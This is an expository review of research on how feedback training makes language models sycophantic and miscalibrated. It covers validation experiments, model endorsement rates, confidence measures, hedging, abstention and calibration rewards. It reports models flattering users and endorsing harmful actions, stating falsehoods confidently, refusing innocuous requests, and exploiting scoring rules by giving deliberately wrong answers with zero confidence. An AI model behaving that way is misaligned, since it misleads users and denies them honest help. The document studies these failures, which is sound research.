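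In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the estimated difference between participants who received validation and those who received criticism. Participants answered on scales of 1 to 7, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

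| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its moral character | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
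| Wish to ask again in future | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Validation made participants more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise or change. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism. Participants still preferred validation, so training a model on their ratings would have rewarded the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

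A warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgement of the quarrel. Neither did telling participants that an AI had written the reply, although they trusted it less than a reply they believed came from a person. Labelling AI advice or making it sound less friendly may therefore do little to reduce the effect. Validating replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why they reduced people's willingness to make amends.

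All these differences are between people who received validation and people who received criticism. There was no neutral group, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from validation making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. A mildly supportive reply that also raised the other side's view might have had a much smaller effect.

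It is also unclear whether participants in the live chat were wrong to feel more justified, because the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous quarrels and no forum had judged who was right. The imagined quarrels did have a verdict, but participants had no stake in them. The effect was smallest for people's own quarrels, which are closest to real use.

Each participant had only one session, and the researchers asked about intentions immediately afterwards. Someone who feels less like apologising right after the session may still apologise the next day. The "dependence" in the title refers to higher trust and a stated wish to ask again, not to a measured change in how often people returned. A single session also can't show whether people would stop trusting a flattering assistant after losing a friend by following its advice, or whether the effect would grow over months of use.

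### Reasons to keep it and reasons to remove it

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt the product and keep using it. They doubt that the market will correct the problem, and they propose that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. They also say that optimising for immediate satisfaction could have produced it inadvertently. *Science*'s editorial summary makes a stronger claim, that the behaviour is "designed to increase user engagement", which the experiments don't show.

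Companies also have a reason to remove sycophancy, since people who rely on bad answers may eventually leave. A programmer whose assistant approves broken code will find out when the code fails. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update is also evidence of this pressure. The company withdrew the update within days, though doing so was publicly embarrassing and users in the A/B test had seemed to like it.

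That pressure works only when users notice the fault. The April update was conspicuous, but many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did not recognise milder validation. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 7% of those who had talked to the validating model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, which is not significantly different from the 8% for the critical model.

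Companies' commercial incentive to fix sycophancy therefore probably varies with the task. It should be strong for code, bookings and other tasks where users soon notice mistakes. It should be much weaker when an assistant tells someone that a quarrel was the other person's fault, because the user may never learn what a franker adviser would have said.

### How often deployed models take the user's side

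The same paper tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, using three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people did.
- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".
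- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature or lying about a missed deadline, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

According to the paper's headline figure, the models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated this as "49 percent more likely", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier version, the endorsement rate on the advice requests is 39% for people and between 77% and 94% for the models. The models' average is 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. If the models had been 49% more likely to endorse the user, their rate would have been 58%. The Decoder correctly reported the gap as 38 to 55 points, depending on the model.

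The 49 matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets of prompts. If the researchers calculated it that way, only the 48 is a difference from a measured human rate. The 51 is for the forum posts, where the human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned. Any independent judge, human or not, would side with some of those writers. The 47 is for the harmful actions, where the published counts include no human answers.

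The rates for advice and harmful actions also leave out most of the responses. A language model classified the responses, and the researchers counted only those that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. They excluded neutral responses and those that helped without comment, because human checkers often disagreed about how to classify them. Across all responses to the advice requests, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for people. The difference in explicit disapproval was larger, at about 3% for the models and 19% for people. Much of the gap in the reported rates therefore comes from how rarely the models told users they were wrong.

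The choice of measure also changes which models look worst. The first two columns of figures use only the clear responses, as the paper does. The last column is calculated from the same counts but includes all responses.

| Model | Advice: endorsed, of clear responses | Harmful actions: endorsed, of clear responses | Harmful actions: endorsed, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78.5% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
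| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3% | 70.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 57.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.2% | 70.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 59.1% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90.3% | 40.4% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 24.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 21.6% | 4.4% |

GPT-5 took a clear position on harmful actions only 8% of the time, but when it did, it endorsed the action in more than half of cases. Across all responses, it was among the models least likely to endorse a harmful action explicitly. That isn't necessarily reassuring, since some responses that took no clear position helped the user without mentioning the harm.

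The GPT-4o in this table is a version from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Withdrawing the update removed an unusually obvious case of sycophancy, but this earlier version was already much less willing than people to criticise a user.

How much validation is too much depends on what people expect from an assistant. Meng (2026) raised questions about the method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* agrees that no single human baseline is ideal. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than a good friend.

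The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on an earlier generation of models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' independent test is more recent, but it measured unwarranted agreement with what users said, while the earlier tests measured endorsement of what users did. Comparing the results therefore can't show whether sycophancy has fallen. Both sets of tests found large differences between models, which suggests that how sycophantic a model is depends heavily on how its developers train it.

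## Whether feedback training makes models voice or hide doubt

A user can't tell from a confident answer whether the model gave it nearly all the probability or only slightly more than another answer. Feedback training could make this better if raters reward a model for admitting doubt, as Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to do, or worse if raters prefer answers that sound sure. Researchers disagree about which happens, partly because they measure different signs of doubt.

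### Four signs of doubt

A model can show doubt about why the sky is blue in four ways:

- Through the probabilities it gives to different answers. In 100 attempts, it might mention scattering 70 times and the oceans 30 times.
- Through verbalised confidence, such as "I'm 70% sure".
- Through hedging words, such as "probably" or "it may be".
- Through abstention, which means declining to answer because it doesn't know.

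In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) group the last two as behaviour. They stress that none of these signals can replace another, and that users see only the text, not the probabilities behind it.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives an example of how a model's wording can fail to reflect its confidence. A model is 70% confident in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it phrases every reply as "The answer is X", so the reader gets no warning about the 15 wrong ones.

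### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

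The table works this out for 100 invented answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 5 points | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |

The ECE is 9 percentage points, or 0.09. Accuracy is below confidence in both bins, so the model is overconfident.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model was right 68 times out of 100, so if it had given 68% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, AUROC is 0.61 for the answers in the table and would be 0.5 if every answer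 had 68% confidence.

### Probabilities before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and took the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence in that option. The base model's confidence generally matched how often it was right. After the later training, which included RLHF, the match was significantly worse.

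The model had not become less knowledgeable. On multiple-choice questions from a range of other exams, the base model scored 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar change in models at Anthropic. The base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. Versions trained with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. This did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

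Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two answers, the one it favours is right 70% of the time, and nothing shows which questions are the exceptions. Training on text prediction minimises the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70%. At 95% the loss is 0.93. Training therefore settles on 70%, which is the accurate figure.

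A reward of 1 for each right answer instead trains the model to give its most likely answer more often. The average reward is 0.58 if the model gives that answer 70% of the time, 0.68 at 95% and 0.70 at 100%. The KL penalty limits this shift, but at β = 0.2 the solution is still about 95%. The answer is right only 70% of the time, as before, so the model's probability is now 25 points too high. The reward depends only on correctness, so this example shows that RLHF can make probabilities overconfident even if raters don't prefer confident answers.

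Kadavath and colleagues removed most of the error with a simple correction, dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two options, this turns 95% into 76% and 99% into 86%, without changing which answer comes first. The same correction worked on three separate tests, which suggests that training had inflated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. This was only a quick experiment, and the researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that the correction can't undo.

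*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) later also recovered much of the lost calibration by using base models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

Comparisons between different models are less informative about the effect of feedback. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 96%. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time. But these models differ in much more than their feedback training, and the paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

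### Imitation or comparisons

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and finished versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table gives the average ECE on MMLU for four ways of measuring confidence.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Finished models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
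| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration was worse in the finished models on every measure. The researchers also ran the finished models without the chat format, to see whether the format caused this. In the first row, the format accounted for less than 3 points of the 16-point rise in error.

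The finished models had learned from both example answers and later stages of training, so these results can't show which was responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version then trained to imitate example answers, and a version further trained with DPO. The researchers counted differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The researchers attribute this to the loss function, since text prediction and imitation both use one that favours accurate probabilities and DPO does not.

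This is good evidence about preference training, but not about human preferences in particular, because the third version, Zephyr, was trained on comparisons made by an LLM judge. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports similar results for Qwen3 4B. Imitation reduced the model's ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO made its confidence less reliable.

Imitation can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. Imitation gives a model accurate probabilities for the examples it copies, so if another model wrote those examples and always sounded sure, the new model may learn to be sure too. Even so, the Mistral comparison and the difference between the training goals are fairly strong reasons to think that preference training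 itself hides doubt at the level of probabilities.

### Answers that appear to be the model's own

A finished model's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four answer options and asked how likely that option was to be correct. They placed the option either in the user's message or in an earlier reply from the model.

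When the answer appeared to be the model's own, the probability of "true" was 15.8 points higher on average. Stated percentages were 18.1 points higher, and confidence stated in words was 26.8 points higher on an equivalent scale. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increases on these three measures were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

Answers in the model's turn were no more likely to be correct, because the researchers put every option there, including ones the model would not have chosen. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore measures its confidence more accurately. On the "true" measure, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 9.8 points on average.

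This result could be consistent with the evidence on sycophancy, even though a model that defers to users should have more confidence in their answers than in its own. In this test the user only supplied an answer and asked about it, whereas models that give up correct answers usually do so after the user objects. The same model could be overconfident until someone challenges it, then give way too quickly.

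The results don't show that feedback training caused the bias. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that base models also tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, though the models had actually generated those answers.

### What models say about their confidence

If training distorts a model's probabilities, one remedy is to ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with five models trained on human feedback, using trivia questions, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

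The researchers first drew ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer to estimate the model's probability for it. They then asked the model to state a probability for a single answer. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess it rated most probable. The table shows the ECE averaged over the three sets of questions.

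| Model | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Asking for a number helped four of the five models a little, and asking for several guesses first helped much more. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not make its stated confidence more accurate.

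Some of the improvement came from the model stating lower confidence overall, rather than from getting better at identifying which answers were wrong. On the science questions, asking for four guesses cut Claude 2's ECE from 0.181 to 0.048. But a measure of its accuracy on the questions it was most confident about fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

This study compares two ways of measuring confidence in the same finished models. It shows that asking a model how confident it is can get around some of the damage RLHF does to its probabilities. People sometimes take the study as evidence that RLHF leaves models able to voice their doubts, but it doesn't compare stated confidence before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show that feedback made the model more open about its doubts.

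The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, because stated percentages had the largest error of all their measures. The main reason is that they asked about all four options, three of which were wrong, while Tian and colleagues asked only about answers that the models had chosen, many of which were right. A model that claimed 100% confidence in all four options would have an ECE of 0.75. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%, but when the answers appeared to be the model's own, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure.

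The test by Tian and colleagues is closer to what a user sees, while the other test better shows whether a model can doubt a wrong answer. It also includes a comparison with base models, which were already poor at stating their confidence as a percentage, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, before later training made them worse.

Learned rewards probably contribute to models' overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in PPO often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct, and that this teaches the policy to be overconfident. Training would concentrate probability even with an accurate reward, and this bias adds to that effect. The evidence suggests that preference training makes models overstate their confidence, and that careful questioning can recover some of the doubt it hides.

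### What hedging words convey

Most users never ask a model for a percentage, so they have to judge its confidence from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
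| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |

Most of the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little. But people relied on answers introduced by "I would answer" about two-thirds of the time, even though the phrase expresses no particular confidence. A model can therefore mislead people by leaving out its doubts, even if it doesn't claim to be certain.

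Hedges can also mislead readers who take them to mean a different probability than the model's accuracy supports. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases such as "likely", and converted these to probabilities in two ways. Using the meanings 123 people gave in a survey, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA was 0.241. Using GPT-4's own accuracy with each phrase on other questions, it fell to 0.082. GPT-4's phrases were informative, but a reader who took them at their ordinary meaning would have misjudged how reliable its answers were.

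In everyday use, chatbots can hedge rarely even when they are often wrong. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots an extract from a news article and asked for the article's headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of responses. Even if every hedge accompanied a wrong answer, about 89% of the wrong answers had none. Ulmer and colleagues also analysed five commercial models and found that their hedging varied greatly with the subject and the conversation. In some cases, confidently worded answers were more likely to be wrong.

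DeVilling argues that RLHF rewards confident fabrication because raters penalise any admission of uncertainty, so "truth carries no gradient". His paper is a philosophical argument without an experiment, and it claims more than the evidence supports. Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness made responses more likely to win comparisons. GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA and improved greatly after RLHF, although OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained questions from the test.

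DeVilling is right that models face pressure not to hedge. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated assertive answers more highly, and Fein and colleagues' reward models picked correct answers less often when those answers expressed uncertainty.

Instructions to raters can make models voice too much doubt. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had made InstructGPT too cautious about simple questions. OpenAI reported that its models could still become overly cautious after RLHF, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". It said that vague instructions to raters could cause this.

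If a model attaches the same disclaimer to every answer, readers can't use it to decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count such excessive hedging as a calibration failure, just like unwarranted certainty. Feedback can make a model hedge more or less, depending on what raters reward. To make hedges informative, raters would have to reward them when the answer is doubtful and penalise them when it isn't, which requires knowing which answers are doubtful.

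### Declining to answer

A model that declines to answer may not know the answer, or its developers may have trained it to refuse that kind of request. Feedback training clearly taught models to refuse for the second reason. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the model to classify responses against a written rubric, and rewarded it for refusing harmful requests in the desired style. OpenAI also rewarded it for answering harmless requests, because earlier training had made it refuse too often.

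In an example from OpenAI, a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 replied that it was not allowed to give information about harmful products and warned against smoking. A later version kept a health warning but also suggested local tobacco shops and duty-free stores. The early version refused on policy grounds, so its refusal did not show whether it knew the answer. Studies that count all refusals together would record the change as a drop in caution, although the model's willingness to admit ignorance may not have changed.

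In the Columbia Journalism Review's test, ChatGPT never declined to answer, even though most of its answers were wrong. The test shows that one finished product failed to abstain when it didn't know the answer, but not what caused the failure.

Part of a model's tendency to answer rather than express doubt exists before any feedback training. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their base models became less accurate and less well calibrated. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A base model is trained to imitate text in which questions usually have answers, so little in its training favors rejecting every option.

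The models contained information about what they didn't know. Kadavath and colleagues trained a version of their largest base model to predict whether it could answer a question before it tried. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864, so the model usually predicted a higher probability of success on questions it could answer than on ones it couldn't. The predictions were less reliable on other tasks. When the model had been trained only on trivia, the AUROC for writing Python functions was 0.687.

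Raters' preferences create an incentive for models not to use this information. Hosking and colleagues found that a refusal lowered a response's overall rating much more than a factual error did. A policy trained on such ratings should learn to guess, and benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" add to the incentive. But this is an inference from what people reward. A direct test would give a model questions it can't answer and compare how often it declines before and after preference training, keeping imitation and safety refusals separate. Without that comparison, the claim that RLHF makes models abstain less is plausible but less well supported than the claim that it distorts their probabilities.

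Developers could run such tests on their own models, but they seldom publish even basic measurements of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration, although the researchers say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's before-and-after comparison for GPT-4 is an exception.

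## Rewards that pay for honest statements of doubt

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average by guessing, and even a 1% chance gives a higher average than "I don't know". Training for a high score on such a test therefore favours guessing, even when the model is very unsure.

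A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the 60% guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and declining is better. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the same guess scores 0.2 on average.

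### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading answers only as right or wrong helps explain why finished models still state falsehoods confidently. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces plausible false statements back to the base model. Producing a valid statement is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The paper proves that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of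 birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

Later training could teach the model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

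Their remedy is to add penalties to the benchmarks that developers already use, and to state the threshold t in the instructions for each question. Some school and university entrance exams have long used penalties of this kind. Stating the threshold matters because a model can't otherwise know how much caution the test calls for. It also allows a check on the model's behaviour: a model that is 60% sure should answer when t is 0.5 and decline when t is 0.75. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay above 67%.)

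### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the argument with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show the same results as scores per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
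|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But even with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored better by declining every question. Neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty, so these scores don't show how well either could adjust to one.

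The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that scoring caused the difference. The comparison also counts against the strongest version of the argument, since OpenAI released a model that declined far more often and scored slightly lower on accuracy. Training a model to reason doesn't always reduce abstention, either. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left questions unanswered more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did.

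OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark affects a model only if developers choose or train models to do well on it. Kalai and colleagues argue for this link but don't test it by training models under different scoring rules. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 and makes the same central claim. The argument is stronger when the right-or-wrong mark is the training reward, because the incentive then acts on the model directly.

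### Overconfidence without raters

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, as measured by a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

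They used this narrower measure because ordinary ECE can fall when accuracy rises toward confidence that was already too high. For example, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding only correct answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They started from the base model, so preference training could not have affected the result. ECE on these questions fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

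On HotpotQA, the trained model's stated confidence was also no better than random guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Raters' preference for confident answers therefore can't be the only cause of overconfidence. A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to state its doubts accurately, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

### Scoring the stated confidence

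A developer can instead reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best average score to someone who states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while stating 1.0 gives an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. In general, stating q when the true probability is p gives an average score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the average score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one.

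Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the size of the gap and an answer had a 0.6 chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0, so the model would be rewarded for exaggerating its confidence.

The Brier score has a loophole when the same model also chooses the answer. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues close this loophole by adding the usual point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

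reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

If the model states its true probability p of being right, this reward averages p². The answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

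The proof holds for any proper scoring rule whose penalties stay within a suitable limit. It fails for the logarithmic score, which, at stated confidence q, gives a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and says so, its average penalty is 0.67, which is more than the 0.60 points it gets on average for correctness. The model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

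### What the calibration reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would sometimes lack evidence it needed. They also trained it separately on mathematics. The table compares the results with the starting model and with training on correctness alone. The unfamiliar tasks include trivia, science and common-sense questions.

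| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
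| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics: RLCR after imitation | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on the trained tasks by less than 1 percentage point and greatly improved calibration. The model's confidence also became informative about whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar tasks. The last row shows results for a model that was first briefly trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It had the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks but also the lowest accuracy there, perhaps because it lost some of its earlier abilities.

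Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model learned to write before stating a number. When the researchers told the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

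### Later results and a dispute over accuracy

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward written differently. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. After training, the model usually gave its wrong answers low confidence, and the share of errors that the researchers classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

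Ma and colleagues found that, on the competition problems, RLCR made Qwen3-8B better calibrated but noticeably less accurate than training on correctness alone. This is consistent with the proof, which describes the best possible policy and not how training gets there. Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, changes that make it more accurate tend to make it more confident too, so the accuracy and calibration parts of a combined reward conflict.

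They solve this by rewarding the two parts of the response separately, the reasoning and answer for correctness and the words that state confidence for calibration. The target for confidence also takes into account how often the model gets the question right over a group of attempts, which is less noisy than a single result. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone and beat RLCR's accuracy by 4.3%. It reduced the original model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

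RLCR also doesn't always help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

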